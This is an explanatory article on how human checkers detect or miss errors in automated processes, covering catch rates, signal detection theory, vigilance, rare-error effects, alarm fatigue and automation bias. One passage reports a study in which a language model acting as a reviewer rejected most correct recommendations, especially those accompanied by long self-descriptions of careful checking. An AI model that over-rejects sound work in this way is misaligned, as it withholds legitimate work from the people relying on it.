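# Human detection of errors in automated processes, and what changes when AI is added

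## What a human check does and how its performance is measured

Human oversight of automation means having people monitor machines and software and overrule them when they go wrong. Banks rely on it for payments, hospitals for scans and drug orders, power companies for their grids, and public offices for benefit decisions. It is much older than artificial intelligence, and people monitored aircraft autopilots and worked in nuclear control rooms long before offices used language models. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of an AI system as an organisation deliberately assigning people to monitor the system and intervene when its output or use creates a risk. In the paper, oversight is successful if it makes harms less likely and less severe, so having a person sign off on every output helps only if that person stops some of the bad ones.

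A checker is a person whose task is to catch an automated system's errors before they do harm. In a company's payments queue, for example, software reads each invoice, fills in the payee, account number and amount, and puts the finished item on a screen. The checker compares the item with the invoice and presses "approve" or "hold". Nearly all the items are correct, but occasionally the software has turned $1,840 into $18,400 or picked a supplier with a similar name. The catch rate is the share of such errors that the checker detects. An escaped error is one that gets past both the software and the checker.

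This queue has a human in the loop because no money moves until someone presses the button. In a looser arrangement, often called a human on the loop by engineers, payments go out on their own while a person watches a dashboard and steps in only on exceptions, such as alerts. In the simplest version, which Gaube and colleagues call handover, a person takes over once the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The looser arrangement needs far fewer staff, but something has to bring exceptions to a person's attention. If the software treats the payment to the wrong supplier as routine, nobody looks at it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warns against relying on the system to raise exceptions, because automated systems often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities, and even one that registers high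 uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case to a person.

### Notice, judge, intervene, correct

In the earlier example, an invoice for $1,840 became a payment of $18,400. The checker has to notice that the figures differ, then judge whether this is a mistake or the supplier billed for a second delivery. If it is a mistake, the checker has to intervene, which takes a working "hold" button, the authority to press it and enough time to do so. Finally, somebody has to correct the item and send the right amount. The check fails if any one of these steps fails. Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Correction is a separate step here because a payment that has been held can still go out wrong if the correction is faulty.

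Whether a checker notices an error depends first on what is on the screen. A checker who sees only the amount the software extracted, without the invoice, cannot find the extra zero. Even with the invoice in view, a checker can miss a very large error. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to credit $280. Two employees missed the error, and a third caught it 90 minutes after posting (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). The bank needed several hours to reverse the entry. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said that other controls would have stopped it from leaving. The bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year.

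Psychologists have names for the typical failures of noticing and judging. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the checker passes the $18,400 because no warning icon appeared. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice, as when the checker accepts the software's new bank details for a supplier although the invoice shows the old ones. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or its lack of an alert, over contrary evidence. Automation complacency is checking a system less than its actual error rate warrants. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events.

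A person can notice an error and still let it through. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Client advisers had the formal authority to override the category. According to the EDPS, heavy workloads, poor training and a lack of guidelines kept them from using that authority effectively, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier academic work: a technical means of overriding the system, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Information helps a checker notice and judge an error, but the Polish advisers lacked much of what they needed to act on that judgment.

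Correction can also fail expensively, even when people notice the error quickly. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. A data-entry error in its loan software instead sent them about $894 million of the bank's own money. The bank discovered the mistake the next day and sent recall notices, which brought back about $385 million, according to Midpage's summary of *In re Citibank* (2022). It had to go to court for the rest. A federal district court first ruled for the lenders, a decision that would have cost the bank $500 million had it stood, according to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022).

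Because the steps happen in sequence, their success rates multiply. If a checker completes each of the four steps correctly 90% of the time, given success at the one before, only about 66% of errors end in a correct payment. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of mistakes in the US food-assistance programme, gives AI an 80% chance of flagging a detectable error and the human reviewer an 80% chance of fixing a flagged one, so 64% of detectable errors are fixed. When ordinary human review ran alongside the AI, a failed fix was more harmful than a missed flag, because flagged cases were not reviewed again, while unflagged ones could still be selected for ordinary review. The difference was small, with 24 jurisdictions reaching their error target in one test and 25 in the other.

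### Counting the errors that escape

For a queue with N items, an error rate p and a catch rate c, the expected number of escaped errors is

escaped errors = N × p × (1 − c)

The formula assumes that the checker stops every error they detect. If intervention or correction sometimes fails, the formula must use the share of errors that are both detected and corrected instead of c.

Suppose the company processes 10,000 payments a month, the software gets 1% of them wrong, and the checker catches 80% of the errors. Of the 100 errors, the checker catches 80 and misses 20. Now suppose the company replaces the software with an AI system that gets only 0.2% wrong. Because errors are so rare, the checker catches a smaller share of them, say 30%. Of the 20 errors, the checker catches 6 and misses 14. Errors have fallen by 80%, but missed errors have fallen by only 30%.

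These figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off. The company still lets fewer errors through than before, but it is now, in effect, running without a check. Even if the checker had caught nothing, 20 errors would have escaped, the same number as before the change. The improvement also depends on how good the check used to be. If the checker had been catching 90% of errors under the old software, 10 would have escaped before the change and 14 after it.

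Catch rates do fall in this way with real software. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, had 801 untrained volunteers each judge twelve pairs of faces. Three pairs showed the same person twice. The other nine showed two different people whom a commercial algorithm would have wrongly matched, with three pairs from each of three security settings. The volunteers were less likely to catch the false matches from the stricter settings, where the algorithm makes fewer of them. Trust in the machine cannot explain the drop, because the volunteers did not see the algorithm's decisions. Nor can the rarity of errors, because they saw as many false matches from the strictest setting as from the loosest. A strict setting matches only the strangers whose faces the algorithm rates most similar, and people also find those pairs hard to tell apart. The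 strictest setting still leaves fewer errors after human review, because it produces roughly a hundred times fewer false matches than the loosest. The lower catch rate could cancel that gain only if reviewers caught nearly all the false matches from the loosest setting.

N rarely stays constant either, because people tend to process more when processing gets cheaper. If the company in the example used its new system to handle 30,000 payments a month, 42 errors would escape, twice the original number. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the same point with a review agency, where harmful approvals rise by 50% if AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate.

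The formula leaves out the harm per error. In this example, reducing escaped errors from twenty to fourteen brings no gain if the average loss per error rises by 43%. An old program that misread digits might have produced many small discrepancies, while a new one that seldom misreads anything could still occasionally pay a whole invoice to the wrong company. The average loss could also fall. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of AI-assisted workflows, treats the chance that an error escapes separately from its severity, and notes that careful reviewers may catch the most severe errors first, leaving the less severe ones to escape. Whether the average loss rises or falls has to be measured in each process.

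### Signal detection theory

A catch rate alone is easy to inflate, because a checker who holds every payment catches every error but also holds every correct payment. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore fixes the rate of false alarms in its model of checking. The standard tool for analysing catches and false alarms together is signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s to study tasks such as spotting an aircraft on a noisy radar screen.

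The theory sorts every decision into one of four outcomes. Holding a wrong payment is a hit and approving it is a miss. Holding a sound payment is a false alarm, and approving it is a correct rejection (the checker rejects the idea that something is wrong). The hit rate is the share of wrong payments that the checker holds, so in this queue it equals the catch rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound payments held.

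Behind the decisions the theory supposes a scale of suspicion. Each payment strikes the checker as more or less suspicious, sound payments mostly low on the scale and wrong ones mostly higher, with some overlap. In the simplest version both groups follow bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. It expresses how well the checker can tell wrong from sound. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the checker presses "hold". Zero lies halfway between the peaks, and a positive value means that the checker needs more suspicion than that before acting. (Most papers abbreviate the criterion to c, which has nothing to do with the catch rate c above.) Both quantities follow from the two rates:

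d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(hit rate) + Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the checker who catches 80% of errors and wrongly holds 5% of sound payments, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.842 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645, which gives a d′ of about 2.49 and a criterion of about 0.40. This checker tells the two kinds of payment apart rather well and leans slightly towards approving.

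The catch rate can fall for two different reasons, and the false-alarm rate is needed to distinguish them. In the example, the catch rate fell from 80% to 30%. The new errors may look so much like sound payments that the checker can no longer see the difference, or the checker may see the difference as well as ever but have become reluctant to hold any payment.

| | Old software | AI, checker sees less | AI, checker holds less |
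|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments in 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 0.13% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.49 | 1.12 | 2.49 |
| Criterion | 0.40 | 1.08 | 1.77 |
| Escaped errors | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Sound payments held | 495 | 499 | 13 |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 94.9% | 94.9% | 99.7% |

A manager who tracks only escaped errors would see no difference between the two AI columns. But a clearer display might help the first checker and do little for the second, who needs a reason to press the button more often.

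Some reluctance to hold payments is sensible when errors become rarer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the textbook rule that a checker should hold a payment only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong payment as from a sound one. Here β is the ratio of sound to wrong payments multiplied by the ratio of what is at stake in a false alarm to what is at stake in a miss. The number of sound payments for each wrong one was 99 under the old software and is 499 under the AI. Under the old software, a checker with 80% hits and 5% false alarms was acting as if a miss mattered about 36 times as much as a false alarm. If the checker keeps that weighting and the same d′, the best response to the rarer errors is to catch about 58% of them with about 1% false alarms. So part of the drop in hits from 80% to 30% may be good judgement, but the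 drop from 58% to 30% would need another explanation, such as flagging attention.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a general framework for human oversight. Laws and ethical guidelines now commonly require oversight to be effective, and they argue that it can be effective only if people detect errors reliably. Researchers can use the theory to test whether any feature of the task, the system or the person changes people's ability to detect errors or their readiness to report them. They also apply the theory to unfair outputs. A checker can compare an amount with an invoice, but has no comparable record for deciding whether a benefit decision is unfair, so somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and misses. The theory is much easier to apply to plain inaccuracies. *Humans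 supervising Artificial intelligence* uses it in two online experiments on a task very similar to the payments queue, in which people validate information that AI has extracted.

### How overall accuracy hides a low catch rate

Many organisations and studies report only the share of decisions that were right, which is nearly useless when errors are rare. A checker who approves all 10,000 payments without looking at them is right 99% of the time under the old software and 99.8% of the time under the AI. The diligent checker in the first column of the table scores only 94.9%, because the 495 false alarms outnumber the 80 errors caught. Between the first and second columns, the catch rate falls from 80% to 30%, but overall accuracy stays the same.

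In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people who answered questions with one form of AI help were about as accurate overall as people without it (61.7% against 62.5%), but they were less accurate on the questions that the model got wrong (20.6% against 36.7%).

Accuracy can also stay level while the criterion shifts. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in word puzzles. Some had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone. Those who only explored the evidence did not. Knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not change the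 criterion. The participants were lay people doing puzzles, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to how bank staff would behave. The same method could still be used to check whether bank staff's criterion shifts when their accuracy does not.

A checker can have a high catch rate and still perform badly, because it may also reject much of the correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models, rather than people, as reviewers of another system's recommendations. Together the models caught more than 99% of the planted errors, but one of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations. This rose to 96% when each recommendation came with a long account of how carefully the system had checked its work.

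Either rate is hard to measure in a live process because nobody has a list of the errors that went undetected. The usual solution is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this with twelve experienced teachers who were reviewing an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers replaced some scores with wrong ones, leaving 26 valid seeded errors after screening, each of which a reviewer could verify from the video. They had told the teachers that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores rather than copy them. The teachers rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. Given one seeded error and one correct score, they rated the seeded error lower about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Assuming bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0.

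Twenty-six errors is a small sample, and a good system produces even fewer. With 20 real errors a month, a measured catch rate of 30% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. A checker who catches all three errors they see has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends the usual correction, which adds half a hit to the hits and one error to the total, so three out of three becomes 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%.

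## Why people miss rare errors when they monitor for long periods

The payments example, in which the checker's catch rate fell from 80% to 30%, was invented, but psychologists have studied such drops since the 1940s. They have found three separate causes: the vigilance decrement (people detect less as a long watch goes on), the low-prevalence effect (people miss more of the things they seldom see) and complacency towards reliable machines. One person can experience all three in a single shift, but the remedies differ. A rest break can restore a tired watcher, for example, but it doesn't make errors more common.

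### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching a radar screen for small blips. The observers were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to the National Academies' review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Mackworth built a clock-like device whose pointer moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double step, which participants had to report. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments generally found that accuracy stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of the decline happened in the first 15.

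*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%. Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A telephone call in the middle of the session, a half-hour break or information about their results helped participants a great deal, while urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

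Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some think watching is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention, while others think the task is so boring that the mind wanders. Depletion fits the finding that detection suffers more when uneventful items arrive faster, even if the share of signals stays the same, because the watcher has more to inspect each minute. Boredom fits better with several studies in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources at once for hours with little or no decline, although they still missed many signals. But in another experiment, which the National Academies also describe, watching three displays at once made performance fall from the first signal. The effect of Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain by depletion alone, since answering the phone isn't much of a rest. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover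 all the results and that several causes often operate together.

Researchers also disagree about what gets worse. In signal detection terms, watchers may lose sensitivity (the ability to tell signals from non-signals) or adopt a stricter criterion (needing more evidence before they respond). Reviews in the 1970s mostly found a stricter criterion. A 1995 pooled analysis of 138 experimental conditions found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that much of this loss could be an artefact. Participants in modern vigilance tasks make hardly any false alarms, so if they become more reluctant to respond, their hit rate drops noticeably while their false-alarm rate has little room to fall. The formula for d′, the measure of sensitivity, then gives a lower value even though they can tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

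To test this, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added lures, the names of animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. They compared responses to targets and lures and found that participants' criterion had shifted but their sensitivity had not fallen. Critics have disputed the argument, and according to the 2025 review, it is wrong to rule out sensitivity loss for every kind of task.

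The watcher may also stop looking for a while. Such lapses reduce both hits and false alarms, so they are easy to mistake for a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. One team modelled all three and found evidence for each. Other researchers applied the method to a larger dataset and found lapses, but did not find a loss of sensitivity.

These results apply better to watching for brief signals than to checking items that stay in view. Most vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. An invoice waiting for approval stays there too. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when the signals are lasting. Someone who watches payments go by on a dashboard is therefore much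 closer to Mackworth's participants than someone who has to approve each payment. The three curves above also came from laboratory tasks with about 30 signals an hour, far more than a good payments system would produce, and participants faced no consequences for missing one. But the decline was first noticed among trained crews in wartime, so neither training nor high stakes can be relied on to prevent it.

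### The low-prevalence effect

A rested checker with the invoice in full view can still miss an error because errors are rare. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe describes the basic experiment, in which untrained volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40% of the same weapons when only 2% of the bags did.

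*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (a very large standardised difference of 1.80). Sensitivity didn't change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, a common sign that weak results have gone unpublished, so the true average may be somewhat lower.

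A checker can therefore catch fewer errors without losing any skill. The checker in the payments example has a d′ of 2.49 and a criterion of 0.40. If the criterion rises to 1.0 and d′ stays the same, hits fall from 80% to about 60% and false alarms from 5% to 1.2%. In a month with 100 wrong payments and 9,900 sound ones, this checker would miss 40 errors instead of 20, but would hold about 120 sound payments instead of 495.

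Such a shift can be sensible under the textbook rule given earlier. If errors become k times rarer relative to sound payments, and the stakes stay the same, the best criterion rises by

ln(k) / d′

The move from 0.40 to 1.0 is the right response to errors becoming about 4.5 times rarer. The luggage experiment made a much bigger change, from one harmless bag for each weapon to 49. Under the rule, an observer with a d′ of 2.49 who caught 80% of the weapons at first would end up catching only about 24%, whereas Wolfe's volunteers still caught 60%. Their d′ may have been different, but we need not assume that they overreacted to rarity. The difficulty in a workplace is that the rule depends on the consequences of a miss, which may differ for the checker and the employer. A clerk who holds a sound payment gets an angry call from the supplier that day, but may never hear about a wrong payment they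 approved, even if it costs the company a great deal.

Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied it in a hospital's breast cancer screening service in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they inserted 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workflow, where cancer is rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases had cancer. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the test session, according to the trade report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* (2013). Some of the gap may come from other differences between a busy clinic and a test session. But readers also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, as untrained volunteers did when targets were rare, and a stricter criterion for reporting cancer would produce both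 more misses and fewer false alarms.

Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices across their studies. In an exception to the usual pattern, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy and people made few errors of any kind.

The size of the effect in an office is harder to judge because it depends on feedback. In many laboratory studies, participants learn after each item whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly tells them there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in studies with such feedback than in studies without it. In one set of experiments on spotting cancerous blood cells, rarity made both novices and experts more reluctant to report one when they got feedback, but had no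 significant effect on either group when they didn't. Payments clerks rarely get feedback after each item, so many laboratory figures are probably too high for them. The mammography result is still a reason not to discount the effect too far, since radiologists in screening clinics don't get immediate feedback on each image either.

In most of the pooled experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, and very few experiments went below 1%. The errors in the payments example are rarer than that. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, got much closer to such rates by analysing millions of searches. The searches came from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them only 27% of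 the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Bank staff may perform differently from players, but the result suggests that detection depends on how often each type of error appears, as well as how often errors appear overall. A checker who regularly sees misread digits may be good at spotting them and still miss the one invoice in several thousand that names the wrong company.

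Some misses come from answering too fast. Someone who has pressed "approve" two hundred times may press it again before noticing a mistake. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer. Haste can't be the whole explanation, since later attempts to reduce the tendency to miss rare targets have often failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes this tendency as stubborn and notes that airport screeners are susceptible too.

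### Complacency towards reliable systems

Wolfe's volunteers searched the bags themselves, so complacency towards a machine can't explain what they missed. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiment on such complacency in 1993. Participants steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulator while an automated system monitored a set of gauges. They also had to notice when the automation failed to deal with a fault. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. In a second experiment, participants only monitored the gauges. They detected failures very well, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable.

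The contrast between the two experiments suggests that people were dividing their attention among the tasks. Steering and fuel needed constant action, while the gauges seemed to need none, so people watched the gauges less. A payments clerk who also answers suppliers' calls and chases missing invoices is in a similar position. The sessions lasted only half an hour each, but bank staff may use the same software for years. That gives them more time to grow used to it, but also more chances to learn where it goes wrong.

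Light checking can be a sensible use of time, so judging whether people are complacent requires working out how much checking the system's error rate warrants. Suppose a wrong payment costs the company $5,000 on average. If one payment in 500 is wrong, checking a payment saves an average of at most $10. If one in 50,000 is wrong, it saves at most ten cents, and a quick glance may be enough. Popular definitions of complacency often ignore how much checking is warranted. Wright (2026), in *The silent threat of AI complacency*, reports on a study that defines it as an employee's tendency to neglect validating AI outputs even when errors are present. By that standard, almost any sampling of outputs would count as complacent, because the unchecked outputs will nearly always contain a few errors.

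### Alarm fatigue

A company can install a detector that flags suspicious items so that a person doesn't have to inspect everything. But when real errors are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. People who get too many false alarms gradually stop taking alarms seriously, which is known as alarm fatigue.

Suppose that 1 item in 1,000 is wrong and that a detector flags 95% of wrong items and 5% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 items, 100 are wrong and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 sound items. That makes 5,090 alarms, of which 1.9% are real. The share improves only if the false-alarm rate comes down a long way:

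| Sound items flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

At 10,000 payments a month, the detector in the first row would raise about 25 alarms each working day, and roughly one alarm every other day would be real.

The low-prevalence effect then also applies to the person checking the alarms. Real errors make up 1.9% of the alarms, almost the same share as the weapons in Wolfe's harder condition, where volunteers missed about 40% of the weapons. If the checker misses 40% of the real errors among the alarms, the detector and the checker together catch 57 of the 100 errors, although the detector flagged 95. The five errors that the detector didn't flag are probably lost as well, because nobody looks at unflagged items.

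Hospitals can count how often doctors override warnings about drug orders, and security teams can count how many alerts their analysts close without action. A high override rate is weak evidence of alarm fatigue on its own, though it is often taken as proof. In the first row of the table, a perfect checker would override 98.1% of the alarms, and one who ignored them all would override 100%. To tell these two apart, someone has to review a sample of the overridden alarms and count how many were real.

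### What banks reported in 2026

Bankers have started to worry about inattentive reviewers. For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, asked 230 US banking professionals which of four human factors posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first (34%), followed by misaligned incentives (27%), a skills gap (21%) and staff using AI without permission (17%). The survey did not measure how many errors reviewers miss, and boredom was not one of the options.

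In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (June 2026), Patrick Hall, the chief AI officer of George Washington University's business school, said that if a reviewer checks a system every day and never finds anything wrong, "your brain will tune out". The consultant Leigh Coney put more weight on exhaustion, arguing that people who try to stay vigilant over every AI output tire themselves out and make more mistakes. Their explanations, boredom and exhaustion, are also the two sides of the old argument over Mackworth's results. If both are right, telling reviewers to concentrate harder is unlikely to work, and Mackworth found that it didn't.

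Ryan Hildebrand, the chief innovation officer of Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, said that the worry about AI used to be hallucinations (content that it makes up), but that its output has improved so much that people may no longer verify it as they should. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer also blamed incentives, since staff rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. She added that an inattentive employee has become much harder to notice. These are opinions, and none of the people quoted gave a measured catch rate, but they fit what the experiments suggest.

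Careful checking can also take more time than the automation saves. Hall gave American Banker the example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. A bank in that position has a financial reason to omit the 11 hours when it reports how well the agent works, and eventually to remove the reviewer.

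## Why people accept wrong outputs when contrary evidence is available

A checker can approve a wrong output even when they are rested, know that errors happen and have the evidence on the screen. For example, payments software might wrongly change a supplier's bank details while the invoice still shows the old ones. One clerk approves the payment without comparing the two. Another notices the difference but approves the payment anyway, assuming that the software has newer information. Both clerks show automation bias, but only the first could be called complacent, because the second did check.

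In 1992 Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots did so, although their instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Researchers at first attributed automation bias to the number of tasks pilots handle at once, but a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera also found it in people who had only one task, such as reading a scan for cancer.

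### The flight-simulator experiments

*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of work with Kathleen Mosier, describes experiments that compared people with and without an automated aid. In one, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

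Of the 100 events in the flights, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. Yet those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

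Overall, though, the students with the aid did better:

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events the aid got wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Each event the aid got wrong lowered accuracy about four times as much as each event it got right raised it. If those rates held, the aid would stop being useful once it got about one event in five wrong. This calculation treats every event as equally important, which few workplaces could do.

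On average, the students believed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they followed it. Errors of both kinds were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, a pilot handled the controls and a co-pilot helped to monitor while doing multiplication problems. Across all conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Crews of two did no better than individuals on either measure.

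If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both should miss only about 10%. The pairs missed far more than that. Perhaps both members relied on the same aid, or each relied on the other, which psychologists call social loafing. The co-pilot's arithmetic may also have contributed. Banks often require two people to approve a large payment, but they can't assume that the second approver will catch most of what the first one misses. For example, two Citigroup employees missed the same $81 trillion entry.

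The same experiment varied the instructions given to students. Telling them that they must verify the aid made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each of its messages. When the two typical errors were explained in advance, students followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, down from 3.84), but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce.

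These results don't show whether people fail to look at the gauges or look and then discount them. To find out, Skitka gave 200 other students written scenarios with a flight computer's report and the gauge readings both in plain view. In one, the computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges showed the second one failing. The students knew how reliable each source was and generally followed the more reliable one. On average they had no preference for the computer, although some consistently favoured it and others the gauges. Skitka concluded that people obey wrong instructions mainly because they don't check them.

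In two of the scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power station, students leaned towards acting when one source recommended action and the other recommended doing nothing. They did so whether the computer or the gauges recommended action. In the flight experiments, the aid always told people to do something, so some of their obedience may have come from a readiness to act that had little to do with machines. The scenarios were also much easier than real work, where a checker seldom has a printed figure for how reliable each source is.

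### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues at Delft University of Technology distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows a system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, like the clerk who never compared the bank details. In the strong form, the person has attended to that evidence and follows the system anyway, like the clerk who noticed the difference.

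Their example of weak bias is a 2017 experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the system increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have shown that the advice was wrong.

An example of strong bias comes from Rosbach and colleagues, who had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, alone and with an AI system. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times, about 7% of all assisted estimates. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

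So looking at the evidence doesn't always protect people, although Skitka's scenarios might suggest that it does. One possible reason for the difference is that a gauge reading is hard to dispute, while an estimate of tumour cells is the expert's own judgement, which they can doubt.

Adopting the AI's answer can also be sensible. For example, if a checker is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no task, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 26% of cases. That 26% consists of 18% of all cases where the AI is right and 8% where the checker is right. A checker who can't tell which disagreements the AI has wrong does best by always accepting its answer, which raises the checker's accuracy from 80% to 90%. But the checker then abandons a correct judgement in 8% of cases and catches none of the AI's errors.

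Jovchevski and colleagues consider a similar objection, that people who defer because they doubt themselves may be acting rationally. They answer that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system can do, however confident the person feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't sure, and an AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contain too few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's, but defers to the system because it is usually right. This seems to be bias, since the officer had a specific reason to distrust this output. Their answer is less convincing for a pathologist who had no such reason and turned out to be wrong.

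The distinction between weak and strong bias matters for blame. Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as a form of negligence when the stakes are high, because the person could and should have looked. In strong bias, the person did look, but was at fault for treating the machine's judgement as more authoritative than their own, and so giving up the judgement that the job required of them. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be right when a system is much better than people at a task that people cannot verify.

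They also say that either charge applies only if the contrary evidence was accessible, meaning that someone with the right expertise could recognise it with reasonable effort. By this standard, a clerk who has four seconds per invoice doesn't have access to the invoice, even if it is one click away. They apply this to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of potential targets, which analysts reportedly approved after as little as a few seconds each. They argue that if the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

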